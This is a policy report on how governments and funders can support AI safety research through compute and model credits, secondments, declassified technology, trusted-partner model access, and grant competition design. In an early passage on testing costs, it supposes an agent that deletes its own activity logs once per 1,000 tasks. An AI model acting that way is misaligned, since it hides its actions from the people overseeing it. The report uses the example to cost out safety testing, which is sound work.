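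### Why AI agents make computing more valuable

Researchers used to need computing power mainly for experiments. Now they can also use it to run AI agents that do some of their work. According to a figure that Frazier and Chandar cite, AI agents at OpenAI do the equivalent of 3.1 days' work for every day of human labour. If the agents' work were as useful as the humans', three people with agents would get as much done as about 12 people without them.

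An engineer who leaves an AI company for a public project gives up its AI agents as well as the salary. Credits for using AI models can replace part of that loss, so they are more attractive than they were when researchers had to run every experiment themselves. They can't replace all of it, because outsiders can't buy the companies' newest models. People still have to decide which experiments are worth running and check the results, so the number of good researchers limits how many credits a team can use well.

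Safety tests on agents also need a lot of computing because rare failures may only show up over many trials. Suppose an agent deletes its own activity logs once in every 1,000 tasks. A team would need about 3,000 trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing this even once. If each trial takes the agent several hours and costs £20, the test costs £60,000, or more than an eighth of an average Alignment Project grant. The team would have to pay again to check whether its fix worked.

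In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British safety researchers $250 million of computing power. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that the pledge is for $50 million a year for five years, provided through Nvidia's cloud partners in Britain. Testing agents is one of the main uses, according to *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (trend, 2026). At Nvidia's valuation, the pledge is worth about seven times as much as the Alignment Project's first round. Imperial College London is among the beneficiaries but had not yet said which projects would use the computing power.

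### The £200 million of model credits

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also pledged support, similar in size to Nvidia's, to Britain's new biosecurity laboratory. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes the laboratory as an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government will provide £100 million. OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access to models and technical support.

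As Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, none of the companies' share is cash. The laboratory can't use the credits to hire a virologist or buy a DNA sequencer. The companies set the prices of their own models, so £100 million of credits may cost a company much less than that to supply.

To value the credits, the government should estimate how much the laboratory would have spent on these models if it had received £300 million in cash. If it would have spent £30 million, the credits are worth £30 million plus whatever it would have paid for the extra use. Their value will also depend partly on how long the laboratory has to spend them. The announcement set no period for the government's own £100 million, so it is hard to judge how quickly the laboratory will grow.

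Access to the models may be more valuable than the credits. A scientist designing a vaccine may need detailed answers about a dangerous virus that the public version of a model does not give. Both companies have promised trusted access, which lets approved users do work that the companies block for others. Funders could not buy this access without the companies' consent.

### Depending on the companies being studied

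The biosecurity laboratory will mainly use AI models to study diseases, but safety researchers often study the models themselves. A company that gives them free credits is therefore helping them look for faults in its own product. Besides creating conflicts of interest, this gives the company some practical control over the research. It could let the credits lapse after an embarrassing paper, or retire a model halfway through a study, after which nobody could repeat the experiments.

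Credits also influence what researchers study. A team with free access to one company's models will tend to test those models, even if a rival's are more dangerous. Researchers who use a model over the internet usually see only its answers, so they can't examine the calculations inside it.

On a public computer such as Isambard-AI, a team can run an open-weight model (one that anybody can download), examine its internal workings and keep the same version for years. However, the results may not hold for the most advanced models, which companies do not offer for download. A programme therefore needs both public computers and access to companies' models.

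A funder can make donated computing credits safer to rely on by accepting them from several companies and signing contracts that set how long each company will provide them. It should also distribute the credits itself, so that a donor can't cut off one team, and keep some cash to replace a supplier that withdraws.

### Ways to lend and attract experts

When a team lacks a particular skill, money and chips don't help, but a government can lend it an expert on *secondment*. The expert works for the team for a fixed period but keeps their original job. For example, a government security engineer could spend six months helping a university group protect its models, without losing pay or a pension.

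Experts can also move into government temporarily. *Meta funds $1 million search for AI talent to boost UK government* (Horton, 2025) describes 12-month placements, starting in January 2026, in the British government's Incubator for AI, which builds software for public services. Meta paid for them through the Alan Turing Institute, a research organisation. The recruits were to build tools with open-source models. Meta was then a leading publisher of open models, so it had a commercial interest in which models they used.

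A *fellowship* pays for a person's work over several years and usually gives them more freedom than a grant for a single project. In November 2026, UKRI (2026) announced 20 AI fellows and more than £39 million to support them. The average of almost £2 million each is over four times the average Alignment Project grant. Only three fellowships came from the scheme that brings AI researchers to Britain. The other 17 went to experts in other subjects who will apply AI to their own work, including an economic historian who will study more than a million handwritten wills. A safety programme could do the reverse and pay cryptographers or psychologists to apply their knowledge to alignment.

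Governments can also change their own employment rules. A special hiring authority lets an agency skip parts of the usual recruitment process, which helps when a candidate has a company offer that expires in a week. A special pay authority lets it exceed the normal salary scale. Both help only if the agency has a budget for the jobs.

Visas can be worth far more to a researcher than they cost to issue. An engineer might give up £40,000 a year to live and work in London, while the government pays only to process the application. The visa is worth less if it ends with the grant, because the engineer may have to leave just after settling in. A funder can avoid this problem by letting people work where they already live, as the Alignment Project did by accepting applications from teams anywhere in the world.

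### How AISI built its staff

The AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff although its salaries stop at £145,000, so it has had to offer more than pay. *The Alignment Project* advertises a structure that lets the institute work like a start-up within government, large computing resources, and priority access to leading models. For people who want to test models before public release, that access is part of the reward, and few employers outside the AI companies can match it.

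The institute's alignment researchers can also help outside teams that win funding to shape their projects, and each team can have an expert to discuss ideas with throughout the work. This is most useful to people who are new to the subject, such as a complexity theorist who has a good idea for checking an AI system's answers but doesn't know that somebody has already tried it. A team of former OpenAI researchers would probably benefit much less.

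The AI Biosecurity Lab is supposed to attract staff in a similar way. The Cabinet Office wants it to recruit from industry and universities and have enough independence to work as quickly as a company.

### American capacity in 2026

The nearest American equivalent of AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets $10 million a year. It recently added "Super Intelligence" to its name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its funding at about an eighth of AISI's budget. At AISI's top salary of about $195,000, that would pay 51 people and leave nothing for computers or offices.

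The centre has also struggled to keep a leader. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days. The next one, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November the centre still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Reporting to the White House could bring the centre more money and influence, but it may also make researchers who value independence less willing to join.

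Congress has considered a larger budget. The bill the House science committee approved in June would allow $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and limit how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. According to Roll Call, Obernolte proposed raising the sum to $100 million and removing the limit, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Unions warned that President Trump's plan to freeze most federal pay in 2027 would make recruitment harder, Government Executive reported.

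This matters for AI Forge, the American safety programme, because the centre is one of its three government partners. The centre is poorly placed to offer every winning team the kind of regular advice AISI provides, although AI Forge can still give universities money and computing power, and DARPA has its own experts. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that any collective action on AI must include rebuilding the government's expertise.

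### Whether lending experts leaves too few elsewhere

A government that can't fill its own jobs has no experts to lend, and each safety researcher it hires may be one fewer for the teams it funds. These problems are more serious the more time advice takes. If AISI researchers spent half a day a week advising each of 60 projects, that would take the equivalent of six full-time staff, about 6 percent of the institute's technical workforce. An agency with ten experts would need more than half of them for the same work.

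Advising can still be a good use of scarce experts' time. Someone who spends half a day a week advising each of ten three-person teams has no time left for research. If that person would otherwise have achieved as much as an average team member, the advice is worthwhile when it makes the 30 researchers more than 3.3 percent more productive. For an exceptional researcher who achieves as much as three ordinary ones, the threshold is 10 percent. A gain that large is plausible for teams new to alignment but much less so for experienced ones, so the best researchers should advise only where they are likely to change what a team does.

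The effect on outside teams also depends on where the government's recruits come from. Hiring an engineer who previously made models more powerful helps safety without taking anyone from outside teams, while hiring a researcher from a university safety group may leave students without a supervisor. AISI has recruited from both companies and universities. Some of its staff plan to stay only a few years, so outside teams may later be able to hire people with experience of testing frontier models that a university couldn't have given them.

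A government needs some experts of its own to choose between proposals and recognise a poor result. If it has only a few, it should use them for those jobs first and lend other kinds of staff. In Britain's cloud pilot, the Hartree Centre, a public computing laboratory, provides software engineers to companies that need help using their credits. An academic safety team could benefit just as much from someone who can keep a large experiment running, and the government could recruit that person from any industry that uses large computers.

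## Offering declassified technology and access to secret information

A government can also offer AI teams some of its secret technology and information as a reward. Governments *classify* information whose release could harm national security, restricting it by law to approved people, and *declassify* it by lifting the restriction. Copying a secret costs almost nothing, but releasing one usually takes permission from several officials, and outsiders may have to spend a lot before they can use it.

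### What governments hold that AI teams might want

| What a government may hold | What an AI team could do with it | Main danger of releasing it |
|---|---|---|
| Security tools, such as software for analysing suspicious programs | Protect its own systems, or train an AI to repair software | Attackers can use the same tools |
| Threat information, such as the methods of foreign hackers | Stop spies from stealing its models | The hackers learn what the government has noticed |
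| Sensor and simulation data, such as satellite images | Train models to forecast floods or find damaged bridges | Rivals learn how much the sensors can see |
| Test methods for nuclear and biological risks | Check whether a model would help someone build a weapon | The questions may teach the dangerous steps |

Test methods are the hardest of these for a company to produce itself, because it would need to know how weapons are made. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) directed two agencies to build classified tests of AI models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, was to test for hacking risks. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, was to test for nuclear risks.

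President Trump replaced that memorandum in June 2026, as EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) reports. The new one directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to help the industry secure its data centres and most advanced technology. This help could include shared information, joint testing and research, and technical support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, the officials have 120 days to formalise these partnerships, which would have put the deadline in early October.

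Most of this technology and information is useful for protecting models and preventing misuse, so access to it is a weak incentive for much of the research that the Alignment Project funds.

### How the United States declassifies technology

A funder first has to find an official who can release the secret. Under the main American order on classification, that is the official who classified it, if that person is still in the same job, or a successor, a supervisor or someone with written authority to declassify. The National Science Foundation, for example, would have to persuade the NSA to release software that would help a grant winner. The NSA would take the blame for any harm and get little credit for the research. If several agencies contributed to the secret, each usually has to agree.

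An agency's leaders can also release information that still qualifies for protection if they decide that the public interest in it outweighs the harm, but this is meant for exceptional cases. Otherwise, a funder could wait for automatic declassification. The White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2010) applies this to records of permanent historical value once they are more than 25 years old, with some exemptions. In 2026 that means records from 2001 or earlier, so waiting works for old satellite images but not for anything about modern AI.

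Nuclear information falls under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which treats information about designing nuclear weapons, or producing the material for them, as *Restricted Data* from the moment it exists. The 25-year rule doesn't apply to it. The Department of Energy decides whether to release it, and needs the Defense Department's agreement when the information mainly concerns the military use of weapons. On the government's reading of the law, even a private person who works out such a design without seeing any secrets has created Restricted Data. This poses a difficulty for an AI company, because its model might also generate such a design without access to secrets.

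Declassified technology can still be subject to export controls, which limit what people may send abroad. Showing controlled technical data to a foreign colleague can count as an export even inside the United States, so a team with many foreign members might be unable to use the technology it had won. To avoid this, the agency has to both declassify the material and approve it for unlimited public release.

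Export controls can apply to technology that was never a government secret. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed them on Anthropic's new commercial model, Fable 5, after a disagreement over its safety. Anthropic then withdrew the model completely, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). The administration lifted the controls on 30 June, but Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access.

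The last obstacle is ownership. Contractors who invent something with federal money can usually keep the patent, and the government gets a licence only for its own use. In that case, the agency can declassify the invention but can't give anyone else the right to use it. If the agency owns the patent, it normally has to give public notice before granting an exclusive licence, and the licensee usually has to manufacture in the United States.

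A federal laboratory can avoid some of these difficulties by signing a *cooperative research and development agreement* with a team. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and patents, though not money, and the two sides agree in advance who will own the results. The agreement doesn't declassify anything or remove export controls. A funder should therefore get every permission before it advertises a technology as part of a reward, because applicants will turn down other offers based on that promise.

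### What earlier releases cost and achieved

Air blurs starlight. Astronomers can correct this by measuring the blur on a bright star and bending a small mirror hundreds of times a second to cancel it, but most objects they want to study have no bright star nearby. In 1982 the physicist William Happer, advising the US military, proposed making an artificial star by shining a laser at a layer of sodium atoms about 90 kilometres up. The military wanted sharper pictures of satellites and better-focused laser weapons, so it kept the work secret. Two astronomers in France, Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie, independently published the idea of an artificial laser star in 1985.

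The US government declassified its research in May 1991. Astronomers got years of experimental results, including evidence that the method worked, but they still had to pay for their own lasers and mirrors. The Keck Observatory in Hawaii began using a laser guide star 13 years later, in 2004. Andrea Ghez's team used it to track stars around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, and she shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work. The release probably saved astronomers years of trial and error, although the French proposal suggests that they would eventually have developed the method without it.

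In June 2012 NASA announced that the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, had given it two unused space telescopes with mirrors 2.4 metres across, the same size as Hubble's. They came without cameras, spacecraft or rockets. NASA designed its Roman Space Telescope around one of them instead of using the smaller mirror it had planned.

The astronomers who recommended the original mission in 2010 expected it to cost about $1.6 billion. NASA's later budget for Roman was about $4.3 billion. Inflation, the pandemic and an extra instrument account for part of the increase, but a National Research Council committee warned in 2014 that using hardware designed for another purpose made the mission more complicated and riskier. The donated mirror does collect about two and a half times as much light as the 1.5-metre one in the original plan. Funders should ask what a team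 must spend to use a gift, and include that sum in the grant.

In the third case, the technology cost its recipients very little. In March 2019 the NSA released Ghidra, a program that turns compiled software back into code that people can read. Security researchers use such tools to study viruses and find flaws, and a licence for the best-known commercial product could cost thousands of dollars. WikiLeaks had already revealed Ghidra's existence in 2017, so the NSA disclosed little by admitting that it had the program.

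The NSA also published Ghidra's source code, which let outsiders look for back doors and fix mistakes. Within hours of the release, a researcher found that one setting could let an intruder run commands on a user's computer. Programmers have since connected Ghidra to language models so that AI agents can use it to analyse software. The NSA benefits too, because it can hire people who already know its tools. Nobody has measured whether Ghidra has helped defenders more than attackers, who can download the same program.

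### Sharing secrets with approved people

When a secret is too dangerous to publish, a government can show it to selected people. In the United States, a company needs a government agency to sponsor it before it can handle classified material. Investigators check the staff who need access, and the company may have to build a secure room and limit the influence of foreign owners. Foreign citizens can rarely get full security clearance, which rules out many AI researchers. Researchers who get clearance must let officials review relevant papers before publication.

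These conditions can cancel out most of the reward. Suppose a four-person team would pay $500,000 for access to a set of secret threat reports. The secure room and its upkeep cost $200,000, and each researcher would give up $50,000 to publish freely. The access is worth only $100,000 to the team, before counting the months its members spend waiting for clearance. Academics will often value the freedom to publish at more than $50,000, so the offer could leave them worse off.

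A cheaper option is for officials to turn secret information into something outsiders can use without seeing the information itself. The NNSA did this with Anthropic, which wanted to detect people asking Claude for help with nuclear weapons. From April 2024, NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers from Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons work from ordinary questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept it general enough to share with Anthropic's staff.

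Anthropic used the list to build a *classifier*, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations with the NNSA, and the NNSA couldn't share all the secrets with Anthropic, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. They used more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear*. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and was right about 96.2 percent of all the prompts.

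Those three figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags up to about 4 percent of harmless prompts could plausibly get all 80 right. Even a much lower rate would be a problem, because real conversations about building nuclear weapons are extremely rare. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, about 99 percent of its warnings will be false.

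The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic began using it on a share of real conversations. People were discussing nuclear weapons because of news from the Middle East, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly labelled these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but the testers were using deliberately suspicious prompts, and a real spy would be more careful.

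When the project became public in August 2025, Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic and the NNSA had already worked together for over a year on using Claude safely in top-secret settings. A start-up without that relationship would have found it much harder to get the same help. Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA.

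### Why a public release can't be a prize

A public release gives teams no reason to be safer, because it benefits all of them, including those that ignored the funder's criteria. Suppose a government tool is worth $300,000 a year to a team, and meeting the safety criteria costs $200,000. If the government publishes the tool, a team gains $300,000 in the first year if it ignores the criteria, but only $100,000 if it meets them. The release may still be an excellent idea for other reasons, as it was for astronomers.

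Promising to publish the tool once any team meets the criteria doesn't solve the problem, because each team would prefer to let a rival pay the $200,000 and then use the tool for free.

If only successful teams get access, meeting the criteria is worth $100,000 in the first year. The government could instead give successful teams the tool a year before releasing it to the public. This head start is worth $300,000 to each team, but it is possible only for secrets that the government is willing to publish eventually.

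| Way of sharing | Does it reward meeting the criteria? | Who benefits | Can the team publish its work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | No | Everyone | Yes |
| Head start, then public release | Yes | Successful teams first, then everyone | After the release |
| Usable product based on a secret, such as the NNSA's list | Yes, if the government limits who gets it | Chosen teams, and others if they share it | Often, with some details removed |
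| Access for people with clearance | Yes | Chosen teams | Only after official review |

Restricting access has a serious drawback when the secret is itself a safety measure. A developer that fails the criteria because its security is poor is the one that most needs the government's security tools, and denying it those tools makes its models easier for a foreign state to steal. It is better to share basic protections widely and reserve more commercially valuable benefits, such as satellite data or early access to a model, for developers that meet the criteria.

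### Trusted partners under Executive Order 14409

The United States began using early access to models in this way in 2026, although companies, not the government, own the models. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directs agencies to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government select together. The partners get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

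The order rules out compulsory licensing. But Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, relays a CNBC report that the government had begun to dictate which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a choice the companies had previously made themselves. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

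Companies want the status, which The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". But the law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that partners may have to disclose sensitive information and agree to keep collaborating with the government.

The programme is flawed as an incentive for safety because the government hasn't published the rules, and a company can't improve its security to meet a standard it hasn't seen. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that officials had shown the framework only to selected companies. The framework excluded open-weight models and didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

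Secrecy also favours companies that already have connections in government. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that smaller and open-source developers were generally left out of the discussions. In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the president to publish the White House framework. They argue in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models, but they accept that some parts may need to stay secret.

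The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy memo by Mingyan Liu, calls for published criteria for trusted partners. A partner would need a specific role in protecting critical infrastructure, enough security to guard the model, and a log of how it used the model. Its commercial gain should also match the benefit to public security. A company that does business with the developer could still qualify, but that business couldn't be the reason for choosing it.

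Officials could check the first three criteria from documents and inspections. The fourth is much harder to check, because a bank would have to estimate how much it would gain from its competitive advantage and from preventing attacks. Officials could instead require partners to share any flaws they find, which would spread the benefit without anyone having to calculate it.

The memo's precedent is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which the US cybersecurity agency created in 2021. It never published clear qualifications, and its first members were mostly very large technology and security companies. The agency's advisers later told it to explain how to join. Avoiding the same mistake would be cheap. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that writing the criteria would cost $2.5 million and updating them less than $1 million a year.

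The memo also recommends that independent research centres run the classified tests, because the NSA now both helps to write them and decides who has reached the threshold. The first year would cost $30–75 million for perhaps 15 to 30 evaluations, or $1–5 million each. These estimates are rough, but they show that publishing the criteria is the easier reform.

The government can publish its criteria without publishing the tests. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, an article in Tech Policy Press, suggests keeping the hacking tests classified while using a public measure, such as computing power, to tell developers whether they face a review. Export controls on computer hardware already use public measures such as processor speed.

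### The risk of misuse

A government can't take back a published secret the way it can stop paying a grant. This makes biological test methods particularly dangerous to release. A list of test questions about how to overcome each obstacle in growing a virus also shows a would-be attacker what the obstacles are. It is safer for officials to run the test and tell the developer only the result, although the developer will find the problem harder to fix without knowing which questions its model answered.

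AI also makes old methods of removing secrets less reliable. The 2024 White House memorandum warned that AI systems had extracted previously hidden information from redacted and anonymised data. Even if blacking out the names in one document removes everything sensitive from it, a model that reads 10,000 such documents might work out who the people are. Reviewers should therefore test a large release with a capable model before publishing it.

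Restricted access reduces these risks but doesn't remove them, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Anthropic had planned to give 150 more organisations access to Mythos, its model with advanced hacking abilities. If each organisation independently has a 1 percent chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 78 percent with 150 organisations and 10 percent with ten, which might still be too high for a weapons secret.

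Sharing can also create risks for the companies. The Congressional Research Service points out that collecting sensitive details about many developers' models in federal computer systems would give attackers a valuable target. Developers should weigh that risk when deciding whether to take part.

### Whether governments are ahead in AI itself

Secret AI better than anything companies have probably doesn't exist, so a funder can't count on offering it to teams. The 2024 memorandum credited American security agencies with pioneering radar, satellite navigation and nuclear propulsion, but acknowledged that the recent transformation of AI happened mostly outside government. One aim of its replacement is to give security agencies models as good as those the public can use. Government Executive (2026) says the replacement reflects a growing view in the White House that these agencies are adopting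 frontier AI too slowly. Breaking Defense reports that the NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos, despite the administration's quarrel with the company.

Outsiders can't rule out that a government has a secret lead in AI, because they have missed a secret lead before. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography, which now protects online payments. The agency didn't reveal this until 1997. But those mathematicians needed little more than pencil and paper, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are much harder to hide. A secret lead is more likely in narrow uses of AI, such as recognising submarines from sonar recordings, where the government has data that companies lack.

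The GCHQ case also shows how quickly a secret can lose its value as a reward. American researchers had published the same ideas by 1978, so the announcement in 1997 changed the historical record but gave engineers nothing new to use. Before a funder spends a year getting permission to release a technology, it should ask the teams it hopes to attract whether they would still want it when it is released.

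## Running the competition and keeping promises to applicants

After deciding what to offer, a funder has to run a competition that good teams are willing to enter. The forms and deadlines affect how much work it takes to apply, the reviewers affect each team's chance of winning, and the funder's record affects whether teams believe they will receive the reward.

### From launch to award

Applicants to the Alignment Project first submitted an *expression of interest*, a short outline of the research with a rough budget. The table follows the timetable in the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*.

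| Planned date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2025 | The fund opens |
| 10 September | Deadline for expressions of interest |
| 17 September | AISI tells teams whether they are on the shortlist |
| 15 October | Shortlisted teams submit full proposals |
| 5–19 November | AISI announces its decisions to applicants |
| Within two weeks of signing the agreement | Work starts |

The UK AI Security Institute received applications from more than 800 teams, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. About one in eight applicants reached the second stage, and about six in ten of those won funding. Reviewers required every project to be relevant, feasible, original and likely to produce something usable, and its team to be capable of delivering it.

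Each shortlisted team spent about four weeks improving its plan and budget with a research sponsor, an expert from the AI Security Institute (AISI). Sponsors also assessed the first outlines, but they did not sit on the final panel because they might have argued for projects they had helped to write. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) also states that unsuccessful applicants would get no individual feedback, so about 700 teams left after the first stage without learning what was wrong with their ideas.

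The UK government announced the winners on 20 February 2026, three months after the last planned decision date, although some teams may have heard privately before then. The fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million in the meantime. At the average award, the original sum would have paid for only about 33 projects. More money can justify a delay, but a researcher whose job offer expires in December has to decide on it before hearing the result in February.

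### What two stages save

Suppose the first form costs a team £2,000 in time and a full proposal costs £18,000 more. In a one-stage competition every team would spend £20,000. With two stages and the Alignment Project's numbers, the average team spends

£2,000 + (101/800) × £18,000 ≈ £4,270

For a team with a gap of £0.9 million between opportunity cost and mission value, the participation condition gives a required reward of

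£900,000 + £4,270/0.075 ≈ £957,000

That is about £210,000 less than the £1.17 million the same team would need in a one-stage competition. Teams that fail at the first stage also find out sooner, so they are less likely to lose other offers while they wait.

The £20,000 figure is realistic. *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of applicants and reviewers for two British research councils. It estimates that each application cost £24,445 in people's time, and that applicants bore 89 percent of this. The grants averaged £849,000, which is larger than the Alignment Project's, and only 11 percent of the people contacted replied.

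A British health research programme switched from one-stage to two-stage applications in 2015. *Assessing health research grant applications* (Morgan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) compared eight competitions before the change with eight after it. The average number of applications rose from 114 to 136 per round, but the programme needed 208 expert reviews instead of 423. The cost of assessing a round, excluding applicants' time, fell from about £149,000 to £105,000. Part of that saving came from cutting the regional panels from ten to eight.

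The average round took 348 days instead of 274, but unsuccessful applicants heard after 195 days. Nearly a year is too long for an AI safety programme, because the models it is meant to study may be out of date by then. Two-stage rounds can be faster, as the Alignment Project's timetable shows, with less than four months from launch to decision.

Two stages don't always reduce the work, however. Two biology divisions of the US National Science Foundation adopted a two-stage process in 2012, partly to reduce the burden on applicants, but the total workload hardly fell and the divisions later abandoned the process (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019, *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*). British health researchers interviewed for *An in-depth exploration of researcher experiences of time and effort* said they had to do much of the planning and get many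 of the approvals before the first deadline.

If teams spend £15,000 of the £20,000 on the first form, the average cost is about £15,600 and the required reward is £1.11 million, so most of the saving disappears. A funder can discourage this by refusing long outlines. AISI's website enforced the word limit, and AISI asked for a detailed budget only at the second stage. The Astralis Foundation went further in 2026 with *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a private call for AI safety proposals with about $10 million to give. The call's first form should take less than an hour.

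### How competition wastes research time

Gross and Bergstrom's theory explains why shorter forms may not save time. In their model, a team has a project of scientific value v and writes a proposal of strength x. It chooses x to make the following as large as possible:

(v + v₀) × η(x) − (1 − k) × c(v, x)

Here η(x) is the chance that a proposal of strength x wins, and v₀ is any private benefit of winning, such as a promotion. The research the team gives up to write the proposal is c, and k is the share of that loss the team recovers because writing sharpens its ideas. When awards are scarce, teams have to write stronger proposals to win, regardless of the form's length.

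If reviewers rank proposals perfectly, teams with weak ideas stay out, and the others write proposals just strong enough that no one else would gain by entering. To write its proposal, the weakest winner gives up as much research as its project is worth. The table shows this case for Gross and Bergstrom's main example, in which projects are worth between 0.25 and 1, good ideas are rarer than weak ones, and v₀ is zero.

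| Share of projects funded | Average value of a funded project | Research lost to writing, per award | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 7.5% | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.13 |

If winning also brings prestige worth 0.25, the research lost at a success rate of 7.5 percent rises to 0.96 per award, which is more than the funded project is worth. Gross and Bergstrom chose their figures for illustration and did not fit them to data. Mistakes by real reviewers reduce the waste, because teams gain less from polishing a proposal if reviewers can't rank the best ones accurately.

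Gross and Bergstrom propose a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws the winners from the rest. If 45 percent of proposals qualify for the draw, the net gain per award is 0.28 even when the funder can pay for very few of them. However, the average funded project is then worth 0.66 instead of 0.86. New Zealand's Health Research Council and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation have used such lotteries for riskier research, but in 2019 Gross and Bergstrom knew of no data comparing the results with those of ordinary competitions.

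The case for a lottery is weaker in AI safety than in the model. All lost research time counts as a loss to the funder in the model, but a safety funder loses little when an engineer writes a proposal instead of making AI systems more powerful. The best project in the model is also worth only four times as much as the worst, and in a young field the gap could be far larger. A lottery makes most sense for choosing among borderline proposals after reviewers have picked the clear winners.

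Surveys suggest the waste is smaller than in the model, at least where applicants have better odds. Pollitt and colleagues put the total cost of applying and reviewing at 13 percent of the money awarded, with about 23 percent of applications succeeding. They also cite an Australian survey in which Danielle Herbert and colleagues put applicants' costs at 14 percent of the health research money awarded. Herbert and colleagues estimated that researchers had spent 550 working years on the 3,727 proposals in a single round.

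These percentages depend heavily on applicants' odds of success. If all 800 applicants to the Alignment Project had written full proposals at the cost Pollitt and colleagues found, the total would have been £19.6 million, or 72 percent of the fund. Some of the time spent writing them would have been useful. In the British survey, 85 percent of applicants said writing a proposal helped them develop new collaborations, and 80 percent said it improved their thinking.

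### Fast grants

An Australian health research centre tried to cut waste by using short proposals and quick decisions. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* reports that applicants to its four rounds in 2012 and 2013 spent about seven days on a proposal and had a decision within eight weeks. By comparison, *Can't We Do Better?* cites survey results showing that new proposals to Australia's main health research funder took an average of 38 days to prepare.

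The comparison makes the short form look better than it is. The fast grants were typically worth only A$60,000 to A$75,000, so people may have spent less time on them because there was less to win. When the main funder halved the length of its application in 2014, researchers spent more time on their proposals, as Gross and Bergstrom's model would predict.

Spending more time on a proposal may not help applicants much. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) surveyed 195 American astronomers and psychologists. Lead researchers spent an average of 116 hours on each proposal, but the time spent had no clear relationship with whether it won. A funder can probably limit this effort, with a strict word limit and a deadline a few weeks away, without losing much information.

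AISI has used a quick process for smaller grants. Its Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, offered up to £200,000 per project. The timetable in the AI Security Institute's *Grants* allowed two to four weeks for the first decision, about two weeks for improving the proposal and up to four weeks for the final decision, so a team could get an answer within about ten weeks.

### When AI writes the proposals

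Competition for grants has become much fiercer since applicants gained access to language models. The Research on Research Institute found that applications to 12 large funders rose by an average of 57 percent between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Applications for the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships rose by 142 percent. In 2025, 5 percent of applications fell below the quality threshold, compared with 20 percent in 2018.

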